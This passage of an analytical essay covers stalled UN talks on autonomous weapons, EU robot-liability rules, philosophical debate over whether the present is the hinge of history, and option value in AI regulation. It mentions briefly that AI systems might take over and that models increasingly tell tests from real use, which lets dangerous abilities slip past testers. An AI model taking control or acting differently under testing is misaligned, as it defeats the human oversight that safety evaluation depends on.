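| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support for the resolutions stayed about the same as their demands grew. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General. The second set up informal consultations in New York, because the United States and a few other countries had blocked a mandate to negotiate. The latest called on the Convention's members to start negotiating.

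The list of opponents changed more than the vote totals. In the 2023 committee vote, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and the United States neither opposed the text nor abstained. In October 2026 the opponents were the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus. The two texts contained different requests, so this doesn't prove that the United States changed its position on the weapons. But it also voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A large majority at the UN is of limited use to a treaty if the countries that build most of the weapons are withdrawing their support.

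### The deadline of 2026

Governments neither launched negotiations on a binding instrument nor concluded one, and accounts differ on which Guterres wanted by 2026. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), writes that he had set a deadline for launching negotiations. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said Guterres had wanted a binding instrument negotiated and concluded by the end of the year.

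They had spent little time on it. In November 2024 the Convention's annual meeting went ahead only informally because Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will.

The expert group did better, adopting by consensus on 4 September 2026 a set of "elements" for a future agreement. Under these, armies should keep autonomous weapons within a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles and had not agreed on what to prohibit.

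The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with rival proposals for what the experts should do next. 日本時事新聞 compares those proposals with the result.

| Proposal or decision | Product | Due | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
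| Draft in the conference papers | New protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Text whose legal nature remains open | 2028 | 10 a year |

The members settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether the text should become a binding protocol. They will have twenty days of meetings over two years, fewer days than the seven countries had wanted for 2027 alone. The conference also failed to agree on its own agenda. Russia dragged out the talks, according to a Guardian report cited in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine, which is using drones in a war, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

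Nakamitsu called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. She has a point, since the new mandate covers a whole text rather than only elements. But the same veto will apply in 2028, and the decision gives Russia and the United States no new reason not to use it.

### Did the weapons arrive first?

The 2015 letter's claim about feasibility has held up fairly well. In March 2021, less than six years after the letter was published, a UN panel reported that the first attack by an autonomous drone might already have happened in Libya (Adevărul, *„Roboţii ucigaşi”, motiv de ceartă între ţările din ONU*).

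It is much harder to say how common such attacks are. In December 2021, experts still assumed that people made the final decision to attack on the battlefield. By August 2026, ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had called autonomous weapons "already a reality". According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Reuters has reported concern about weapons with autonomous functions, under varying degrees of human oversight, in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The Associated Press wrote in November that activists knew of some cases in which drones had struck targets independently, but that armies had not yet widely adopted such drones.

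Public information often doesn't show what a human did in an attack. Suppose an operator picks out a tank on a screen, and the drone flies the last kilometre by itself after losing its radio link. A second drone is told only to look for tanks. The wreckage would look the same in both cases, but only the second drone fits the definition. An army has reason to say that a person was in charge, while treaty campaigners have reason to say that such weapons are already in use. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would face the same difficulty, because they could count drones but would need to see the software and the operator's records to know how an army had used them.

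### The argument against letting machines kill

The moral objection to autonomous weapons begins with the idea that anyone who kills in war must at least judge that the target is legitimate. A soldier who sees a man lower his rifle can decide not to fire, but an autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a stored description of a target, and no person considers the man at all. On this view, a machine should not make the decision even if it applied the law perfectly. After the committee vote of 2023, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions that involve killing or harming people.

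Armies already kill people nobody has looked at, though. A gunner who shells a crossroads doesn't know who is standing there. Critics of autonomous weapons can answer that the gunner chooses where and when to fire. The ICRC warns that users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. This is a difference of degree, and it shrinks if the weapon can search only one field for ten minutes. The objection is therefore strong against a machine that hunts people across a city for a week, but has little force against a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

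The main military reply is that autonomy can save civilians. The United States has long pointed to precision, and in November 2026 it argued that autonomous functions reduce the risk to civilians if armies use them properly. Suppose such weapons would kill half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same battles. Someone who opposed them only because of civilian deaths should then want more of them. Someone who thinks it wrongs a person to be killed because of how a machine classified them could still object, but would have to accept the additional deaths. No public data are good enough to show whether the supposition is true. Even if fewer civilians died on average, there could be a new kind of risk, because a software fault, unlike a frightened soldier's mistake, is repeated in every copy of the weapon.

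Lawyers who oppose a new treaty point out that the laws of war already apply. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. If an attacker cannot follow these rules when using a weapon in a crowded town, using it there is already illegal. The United States says nobody has shown that further limits are needed. The ICRC answers that an attacker can follow the rules only by predicting what the weapon will do. Existing law lets each army decide how much unpredictability is too much, and a treaty could set a common limit.

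According to the expert group's text, responsibility for using these weapons cannot pass to a machine. A person must therefore answer for a strike, but it seems unfair to blame a commander for one she could not have foreseen. It is easier to justify blaming her for launching a weapon whose behaviour she knew she could not foresee. This supports the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its proposed ban on those that target people depends more on the moral objection. The ICRC would restrict all other autonomous weapons without banning them.

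A government may accept all of this and still refuse to sign because its rivals won't. 日本時事新聞 makes this argument about Japan, whose neighbours Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution while China abstained. A protocol without them would bind Japan without restricting their weapons. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons without any human involvement, but wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones. The argument is weaker if a country would give up the prohibited weapons anyway, because a binding promise would then require little more of it.

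### Closed, moved or never sharp?

It is probably too late to keep autonomous weapons off the battlefield altogether, as the members of the Convention did with blinding lasers. If the report from Libya is correct, that deadline had passed by early 2021, when the official talks had produced only principles.

Bans on particular types of autonomous weapons remain possible. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for generations before a group of willing countries banned them and put pressure on the rest, which, according to Stern, largely worked. A late ban is harder because countries have already built factories, stocks and training around the weapon. The UN human rights office also warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people could spread to armed groups and criminals, who don't sign treaties. These problems grow gradually, and no event in 2026 made them suddenly worse. The 2026 deadline may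 have more to do with Guterres leaving office at the end of that year than with drones.

There may never have been a window for a binding treaty that includes the leading military powers. Russia and the United States resisted one in 2021 and again in 2026. More days of meetings in 2015 would have helped only if those governments cared less about the weapons then, before they had invested so much in them, which is plausible but hard to test.

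### The European Parliament's request

The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 dealt with ordinary robots and civil law, including the rules on who pays for damage. Suppose a care robot that learns from experience drops a patient. The manufacturer says the robot was sound when it left the factory, the care home says its staff followed the manual, and the patient cannot tell who made the mistake. The Parliament wanted legislation on such questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, a period that ends between February 2027 and February 2032.

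The resolution also raised the possibility of a legal status for robots. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property and appear in court, and a robot with a similar status could owe the patient compensation. Experts objected, and there are good practical reasons to side with them, whether or not a robot could have feelings. A robot owns nothing, so it could pay only if someone had given it money or insurance. Compulsory insurance could compensate the patient just as well without making the robot a person. If the new status also limited what the manufacturer owed, it would make careless design cheaper. Companies shield their shareholders in much the same way, but the people who run them can fear losing their money or their jobs, whereas a court cannot deter a robot by fining it.

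The European Union has since taken a more conventional approach. The Commission proposed separate rules on liability for AI but later withdrew them. A new Product Liability Directive and a Machinery Regulation cover some of the same issues. The first makes producers pay for harm from defective goods, and the second sets safety requirements that machines must meet before sale. The AI requirements for machinery are due by August 2028, eleven and a half years after the resolution. If the Commission meets that date, they will fall within the Parliament's period.

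So the Parliament made its request early enough, although the result differs from what it had imagined. The Commission withdrew the liability proposal, but it can propose such rules again at any time. The delay may make it harder for people injured by robots in the meantime to win compensation. But if legislators had rushed in 2017, they might have enacted the legal status before hearing from its critics. Companies would then have arranged their contracts and insurance around it and had a reason to defend it.

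### How much can two cases prove?

These dates were of different kinds. The 2015 letter forecast what engineers would be able to build, and it was roughly right. Guterres's date was a target for diplomats, and they missed it. The Parliament's 10 to 15 years were a planning period, which has not ended. None of them was strictly a closing date. The failure in Geneva therefore does not show that the warning about the weapons was false, nor does the accuracy of the warning show that a treaty had to come by 2026.

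One missed deadline and one undecided case are weak evidence about deadlines in general. Even if both were clear misses, governments that met half of all such deadlines would still miss two in a row a quarter of the time. The two cases are also famous partly because people kept arguing about them, whereas problems that governments solve early get little attention afterwards. Few people now cite the protocol on blinding lasers, for example, as a deadline that governments met. A fair test would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, with the option, the date and the reason for the date recorded for each.

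## Is the present really more influential than other times?

People who want to improve the long-run future can act on today's deadlines or save their money for a later century. The better choice depends on how much good they can do now compared with the people who come after them. Knowing which past deadlines proved real wouldn't settle the choice. Parfit thought the present was the hinge of history, and most of the careful work on this question comes from the dispute over whether he was right.

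### Spending now or saving for later

MacAskill points out that someone who plans to give money away could instead invest it and leave it to younger people with the same values, who could then do the same. At a real return of 5% a year, the sum would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years. The world economy would also have grown, but if the return is one percentage point above economic growth, the fund's share of the economy would still be about seven times as large. If civilisation lasts a billion years, a delay of two centuries uses up almost none of that time. So people who care about the whole future need a reason to spend their money today rather than invest it.

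One reason to act now would be that money does far more good today than it will later. MacAskill defines the "influentialness" of a time as the good someone can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. Investing here includes recruiting more people who care impartially about others, as well as buying shares. He takes the hinge of history claim to mean that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, for example in the top million of a civilisation that will one day spread to other stars.

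On this definition, influence depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. Suppose the right use of some money would do 1 unit of good, and a donor has a 60% chance of picking it, while a successor would have an 80% chance. The donor should be willing to sacrifice up to 0.2 units of good to pass the decision on. But influence doesn't depend on what people actually do. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if they never spoke to him.

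### A one in a million trillion chance

MacAskill first argues from the number of people still to come. He relies on what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption, that before looking at any particular evidence, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. By this rule, a random Scot's chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If humanity settles just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, each with as many people as Earth, a trillion trillion people are still to come. A person's chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

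Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability, or prior. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. A medical trial that only just reaches the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 is conventionally called "decisive". Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a factor of about ten million. MacAskill thinks the arguments of Bostrom and Ord, which are informal and mostly about technology that doesn't exist yet, cannot be that strong.

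He also finds the conclusion "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, and most orders arouse no suspicion. But if the cards come out in perfect order by suit, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. In the same way, people who conclude that they live at the most important moment in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. They notice the events around them more than those of other centuries. Many of them, including MacAskill, also want the world to do more about extinction, which gives them a motive to find the danger large. He quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin in ancient China to crush the rival lords because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages".

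In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 blog post that became the paper, MacAskill guessed that a century that was not the hinge would still have perhaps a one in a hundred chance of looking like it, since people who lived through the Reformation or the world wars had good reason to think theirs was. If so, the fact that a century looks like the hinge raises the odds that it is by a factor of at most 100. He put the probability that this is the most influential time between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt made-up and unstable. He also considered that future historians might run many simulations of the most important century, in which case anyone who seems to live in it is probably in a simulation. He preferred the more mundane explanation that some of the arguments for a hinge are weak.

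### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the claim differs from Parfit's. Parfit called the present dangerous because there might be no future, whereas MacAskill's version assumes a very long one. Anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would know that humanity would survive, and so would see no urgency in preventing extinction. Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a real chance that there will be very few.

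This changes the prior. Let *N* be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. If *N* were known, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/*N*. When it isn't known, the self-sampling assumption requires taking 1/*N* for each possible value and averaging the results by their probability:

Pr(top million) = Σ Pr(*N* = *n*) × 1/*n* = E(1/*N*)

The average of 1/*N* can be far larger than 1/E(*N*), the result of averaging *N* first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, so that *N* is 7,700, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion are to come, so that *N* is 10¹⁸. The average of *N* is 9 × 10¹⁷, and 1 over this is about one in a million trillion. But the average of 1/*N* is at least 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times larger. This is because the long future accounts for almost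 all of the average of *N*, while almost all of the average of 1/*N* comes from the short future, in which it is fairly easy to be in the top million of only 7,700 million people.

Mogensen's arithmetic is right, but it supports Parfit less than it seems to. Nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from the case in which humanity is about to die out. If there is a long future, the chance that people today are the most influential in it remains one in a million trillion. MacAskill had already made this point in a correction to his blog post in March 2020. He agreed that the overall prior depends on how long civilisation might last, but said the disputed claim is both that people today are the most influential and that an enormous future lies ahead. Anyone who thinks humanity will probably survive if it acts wisely now has to give a substantial probability to both being true together.

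A better reply to the tiny prior is that people today know they are not a random pick from everyone who will ever live. About a hundred billion people have lived so far, all of them on one planet. If the million most influential people are all among the first 200 billion, then anyone who knows they are in that group has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being one of them, however many people later fill the galaxy. Evidence that humanity is at an early stage can therefore justify most of the increase in probability that MacAskill thought no informal argument could justify.

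MacAskill accepts part of this. People on a single planet can reach nearly everyone else at once, and one person's resources are a larger share of the total than they would be in a galactic economy. Growth is also unusually fast. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so the current pace can't last long by the standards of a billion-year civilisation. MacAskill considers this the strongest reason to think the present is unusual, because a period of rapid invention is more likely to include the few decisive inventions. But it applies to any century in which growth is still fast, so it does little to help a donor choose between 2026 and 2226, which are both early.

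### Does influence grow with knowledge?

MacAskill also argues from history. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw, probably saw nothing wrong with slavery, and had never heard of any danger to the whole species that people could reduce. MacAskill would rather such a person had saved their money for people today than spent it trying to improve the long-run future. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value creating new people, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. If knowledge keeps growing, people in 2200 will see today's donors in much the same way, so today's donors should save for them.

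Mogensen notes that nearly all of these comparisons are with the present. MacAskill says little about whether people in 1600 had more influence than people in 1200, so he has shown one large rise rather than a steady trend. The claim that influence grows over time is also odd, since people can affect those who live after them but not those who lived before. MacAskill can make it only because he counts much of earlier people's effect on later people as investment, and Mogensen doubts that anyone can clearly separate investment from direct spending.

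MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment. Yet he says that people in 1600 may have had one great opportunity for direct influence, by shaping lasting values through religious institutions, and recruiting altruists also shapes values. Mogensen asks whether paying someone else to recruit altruists, or helping existing altruists gain power, would count as investment. The obvious definition of investment, anything done for the sake of the distant future, is too broad for MacAskill's readers. They think the distant future matters most, so everything they did would be investment, and they would have no choice between spending and saving.

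MacAskill's account of influence has two smaller problems. First, he says that the expected good of an action depends on the probabilities people today would give, but he also counts the ignorance of people in 1600 against their influence. Second, he defines influence by how much good a person could do, but bad morals affect only what a person would choose to do. Mogensen suggests fixing both problems by asking how much good people in 1600 would have achieved if they had tried to do as much as possible. Their own beliefs would be used to work out what they would have done, and today's beliefs to judge how much good it would have achieved.

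His most important objection is that donors need to compare the good they can do by spending directly with the good they can do by investing, which may have risen just as fast. If the two had always been equal, a rise in one would be no reason to prefer the other.

That could happen only if savings often failed to reach the people they were meant for. Suppose a dollar does twice as much good a century from now and earns 5% a year until then. It grows about 130-fold, so it does about 260 times as much good as a dollar spent today. A yearly risk of about 5.4% that the money disappears, or that its trustees use it for other purposes, would cancel that advantage. Few funds from 1600 still exist and serve their founders' aims, because wars, confiscation and changes of mind have ended most of them. The case for saving over centuries therefore depends at least as much on institutions lasting as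 on knowledge growing.

### Why higher risk need not make prevention more valuable

Parfit and Ord think the present is special because humanity might soon destroy itself. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a simple model from Ord to show that, contrary to intuition, reducing a greater danger is often worth no more than reducing a smaller one.

Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the risk that humanity dies out in any given century, and assume that both stay constant. The expected value of the future is then

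*V* = *v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later risks. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. If it gets through, it has this century, worth *v*, plus everything afterwards, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

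*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is expected to be shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life (0.5*v*), and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing this century's risk completely gains no more than one century. A cut of a fixed size is worth less when the risk is high. Taking one percentage point off a risk of 20% gains 0.05*v*, compared with 0.5*v* for a risk of 2%.

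Thorstad tries several ways around this result. If the value of each century grows steadily, with the tenth from now worth ten times the present one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20% and 50*v* when it is 0.2%. If people could cut the risk by 10% in every future century, the gain would still be only about 0.56*v* at a starting risk of 20%. In both cases the gain is smaller when the risk is higher. Someone who believes the danger is great and permanent should therefore put relatively more effort into helping people alive now.

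The assumption that changes the result is that the danger will end. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has become powerful without becoming wise. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a lower level *s* for good. The gain becomes

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period and can never exceed *fv*. The rest is the benefit of reaching safety, which can be very large. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a relative 1%, from 20% to 19.8%.

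| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.20*v* | 2.0*v* | 20*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.09*v* | 0.83*v* | 8.2*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.04*v* | 0.28*v* | 2.7*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.01*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.30*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* |

If the danger never ended, the gain would be 0.01*v*. It would be 2,000 times that amount with one dangerous century and a later risk of 0.01%, but only thirty times that amount with twenty dangerous centuries, because humanity has just over a 1% chance of surviving that long, whatever people do about this century. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for the person to go to great lengths to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they would do better to enjoy the days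 that remain.

If the dangerous period is short, greater danger makes prevention more valuable. If the danger lasts one century and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, a 1% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 20*v* when that risk is 20%, but only 2*v* when it is 2%. Parfit and Ord can therefore keep their conclusion if they can show that the risk will soon fall almost to zero.

### What could end the danger?

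Thorstad doubts that they can. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still, so their reasoning seems to imply that the risk will rise. He looks for something that could cut the risk 2,000-fold, from 20% to 0.01%.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or why it would have so large an effect. If humanity became more united, he argues, a country with 5% of the world's people would act for everyone instead of only for itself. But that country would already bear a twentieth of the loss if everyone died, so its reason to prevent extinction would grow only twentyfold.

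Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Risk would first rise and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils but sees two weaknesses. First, the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction worry about technology, and safety research can itself create dangers, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Second, the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

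Settling other planets, as Parfit suggested, would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at about one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six overall. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken control of the Earth. Settlements many light-years away might be safer, but people won't build them for a very long time.

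In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) leaves out AI, saying it would take more than one paper to discuss, and claims only that the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis that don't appeal to AI are too weak. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that AI, and AGI in particular, is their main reason for believing it. They think humanity faces the danger of superintelligence arriving only once. If the first such systems take over, the future is lost. If they serve human aims, they can stop later systems from taking over, detect new diseases early and enforce treaties on weapons, so the dangerous period could end within decades.

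This is the strongest argument for a short time of perils, because it explains both why the risk is high and why it might fall so far. But it requires AGI to achieve a great deal. At a risk of 0.01% a century, civilisation could expect to last about a million years, which would need protective institutions about as durable as the permanent regimes MacAskill later warned about. If AGI instead leaves several rival powers with new weapons, it could prolong the danger.

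Defenders don't have to be sure that AGI will end the danger. If the risk has a 10% chance of falling to 0.01% after one dangerous century and otherwise stays at 20% permanently, the 1% cut is worth about 2*v*. That is a tenth of the figure in the table but 200 times its value if the danger were certain to last. At a 1% chance, the cut is still worth about 0.2*v*. Thorstad's doubts would have to justify a probability well below 1% to reduce the value of prevention to the level in his simple model.

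This calculation is easy to get wrong, though. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 40% a century forever or 0.01% a century forever. The average risk this century is about 20%, and the average value of the future is about 5,000*v*. Multiplying the average reduction in risk by the average value of the future gives a gain of 10*v* for a 1% cut in this century's risk. The true figure is 0.01*v*, since the risk is constant in both cases. The multiplication combines the high risk of one case with the long future of the other, but prevention is that valuable only if both occur in the same case.

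When AGI will arrive also matters to this dispute, but far less than whether it will end the danger at all. If AGI ends the danger after two centuries instead of one, the gain in the table's last column falls only from 20*v* to 16*v*. So someone can accept a time of perils and still have no reason to prefer work done this year to work done in 2050, if both reduce this century's risk by the same amount.

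### How MacAskill changed his mind

In 2025, an interviewer for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked MacAskill about his earlier scepticism. He replied, "I've really changed my view on AI timelines." He now took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive in three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion.

He gave two reasons. His earlier argument took what forecasters call the outside view, which assumes that long-running trends will continue and that the present is probably not special. The inside view works from the causes behind a particular case. Since writing the article, he had informally compared the two and thought the inside view had "consistently had the right answer", for example on the spread of the coronavirus, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. This answers his suspicion that anyone who thinks they live at the hinge of history must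 be reasoning badly, because a good record is the best evidence of good reasoning. But the record he describes is short. He wished he had kept score more formally, and he acknowledged that superforecasters did not share many of his new views.

His other reason was that the evidence about AI had become much better. Researchers could now measure how well AI did at machine-learning research, and they had documented how fast computing power and algorithms were improving. Investment in AI was also rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. For that reason, he said, "the next five or 10 years really are a special time".

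MacAskill has since acted on this view. He had spent a year on proposals for a safe transition to superintelligence by February 2026, when Wiblin (2026) interviewed him again. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists work from that year on the character of AI systems, an international AGI project and world government.

If he is right about AI, his old argument from growing knowledge still applies, but over a much shorter period. If AI packs a century of research into a decade, people in 2040 may understand both science and ethics far better than people do now, which is a reason to leave decisions to them. But some decisions can't wait until 2040, for the reasons that MacAskill and Moorhouse give in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

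### Now against later

A donor deciding whether to act now only needs to compare the present with times their money can reach. Nobody can send money to the past, and hardly anyone can expect to send it a million years ahead. MacAskill concedes that the comparison should be limited to reachable times, perhaps the next thousand years. He still thinks the present is unlikely to be the best of these times, and adds that rapid change makes long-term plans less reliable.

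For most choices about AI, the relevant period is much shorter than a thousand years. At an annual return of 5%, a fund grows about 2.7-fold in twenty years. If there is no risk of losing the money and each extra dollar does as much good as the last, a donor should spend today whenever a dollar does more than 2.7 times as much good now as it would in 2046. Over 200 years, the required ratio is about 17,000. Both ratios are lower if the money might be lost or if a larger fund would run out of good projects. A ratio of three is plausible for work on an option that closes in 2031, because in 2046 the donor would have to find something else to fund. The same work may deserve no priority if the option will still be open in 2046.

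Some early work on AI counts as saving under MacAskill's broad definition. Training officials to judge technical advice builds up a resource for later use, much as recruiting altruists does. Someone who accepts every argument in his 2020 paper could still fund that training now, as long as it takes years and the officials will stay in their jobs.

A case for urgency therefore has to show that particular options are better now than they will be later, not that this is the most important time in history. Li Si made that larger claim about his own time, but he also warned the ruler of Qin that if he waited, the rival lords would recover their strength and form an alliance against him. The ruler could judge how likely that was from what he knew about the lords, without comparing his time with 10,000 others.

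## Should governments act before the evidence is in?

A government may believe it is about to lose an option without knowing whether it will ever need it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI changes quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects on society. Officials who act too early may entrench a rule that is ineffective or even harmful, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to a danger that turns out to be real.

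The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments have to resolve the dilemma themselves. It is harder to resolve for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that AI-generated images cause harm and that AI is used to attack poorly secured computer systems. For risks from more capable future systems, they rely on models, laboratory studies and theory. A parliament can therefore have enough evidence to ban fake intimate images while knowing very little about whether people could lose control of AI.

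Governments that wait may still not get the evidence they need. Models can increasingly tell tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes two opposite answers. Supporters of "permissionless innovation" want governments to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Supporters of the precautionary principle would restrict the most advanced models until their developers adequately prove them safe. Bullock rejects both. Each assigns the burden of proof in advance, which does little to help governments decide when nobody can meet that burden yet.

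### What is waiting worth?

Economists studying forests and dams worked on a similar problem in the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one analysis in 1974, and Claude Henry published another the same year. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

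Suppose the road is worth 100. The forest is worth 180 if later generations value it highly and nothing if they don't, and the two are equally likely. On average the forest is worth 90, so planners who must decide today will build the road. If they can wait until they know, they will build it only if the forest is worthless. The expected value of waiting is 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 100, or 140, which is 40 more than building today, so the planners should wait unless the delay itself would lose more than 40.

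This gain is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula, which for the road becomes

option value = E[max(*B*, *P*)] − max(E[*B*], E[*P*])

where *B* is the benefit of building, *P* the benefit of preserving, and E an average over the possible outcomes. It compares choosing after learning the truth with choosing on the averages. It can never be negative, because planners who have learned something can always ignore it. But Fisher points out that the option is worth something only if people learn by waiting and are still free to act on what they learn. If the forest will burn down next summer anyway, or if nobody is studying its value, waiting gains nothing.

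Option value can also matter less than the basic estimates. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified preserving more forest. But the result depended much more on estimates of the forest's value, such as its value to people in other countries. The same may be true of AI, where estimates of the harm differ by far more than a factor of two.

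### Which step can't people undo?

In the Paris example, building the road is the irreversible step, so uncertainty is a reason to postpone it. With AI, either a company or a government may take the irreversible step. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a temporary ban on releasing it keeps the choice open. But a law that makes every factory replace its robots forces an irreversible step, because the factories can't recover the money if the danger proves imaginary.

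The OECD chapter describes both kinds of irreversibility in climate policy. Governments that act may waste money they can't get back, but if they wait, the warming may be impossible to reverse. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, adds that acting also brings political inflexibility, since governments find it hard to change a policy once they have adopted it. In environmental economics, he notes, sunk spending and political inflexibility often affect the best policy more than irreversible damage does. That finding shouldn't be applied to AI without new estimates, because carbon dioxide builds up over decades, while thousands of people can copy a model in a day.

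*The Value of Waiting*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, uses real options theory to defend waiting. It compares a regulator with a company that can postpone an investment. The regulator holds a "regulatory real option" because it can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more. The essay therefore argues that the loss of this flexibility should count against a new rule when its value is assessed.

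In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reply that not acting is itself a decision that shapes society, and compare waiting with letting pollution build up before cleaning it up. But they concede that rules passed now may pursue the wrong goals. AEI's argument works as long as the regulator still has its authority, and something left to regulate, when the information arrives. The comparison with a company's investment leaves out the chance that the regulator will have lost one or the other, which can determine whether governments should wait.

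### A worked example

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a certain danger is real. If it is, it will cause a harm of 100 unless the government adopts a rule that costs 10 and prevents the harm completely. A government that had to make a permanent decision today would adopt the rule, since its cost of 10 is less than the expected harm of 20.

Now suppose it can wait a year and learn the truth, but there is a chance *q* that the rule will no longer be possible by then. If the danger isn't real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, the government either pays 10 for the rule or, with chance *q*, suffers the harm of 100. The expected cost of waiting is

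0.2 × [10(1 − *q*) + 100*q*] = 2 + 18*q*

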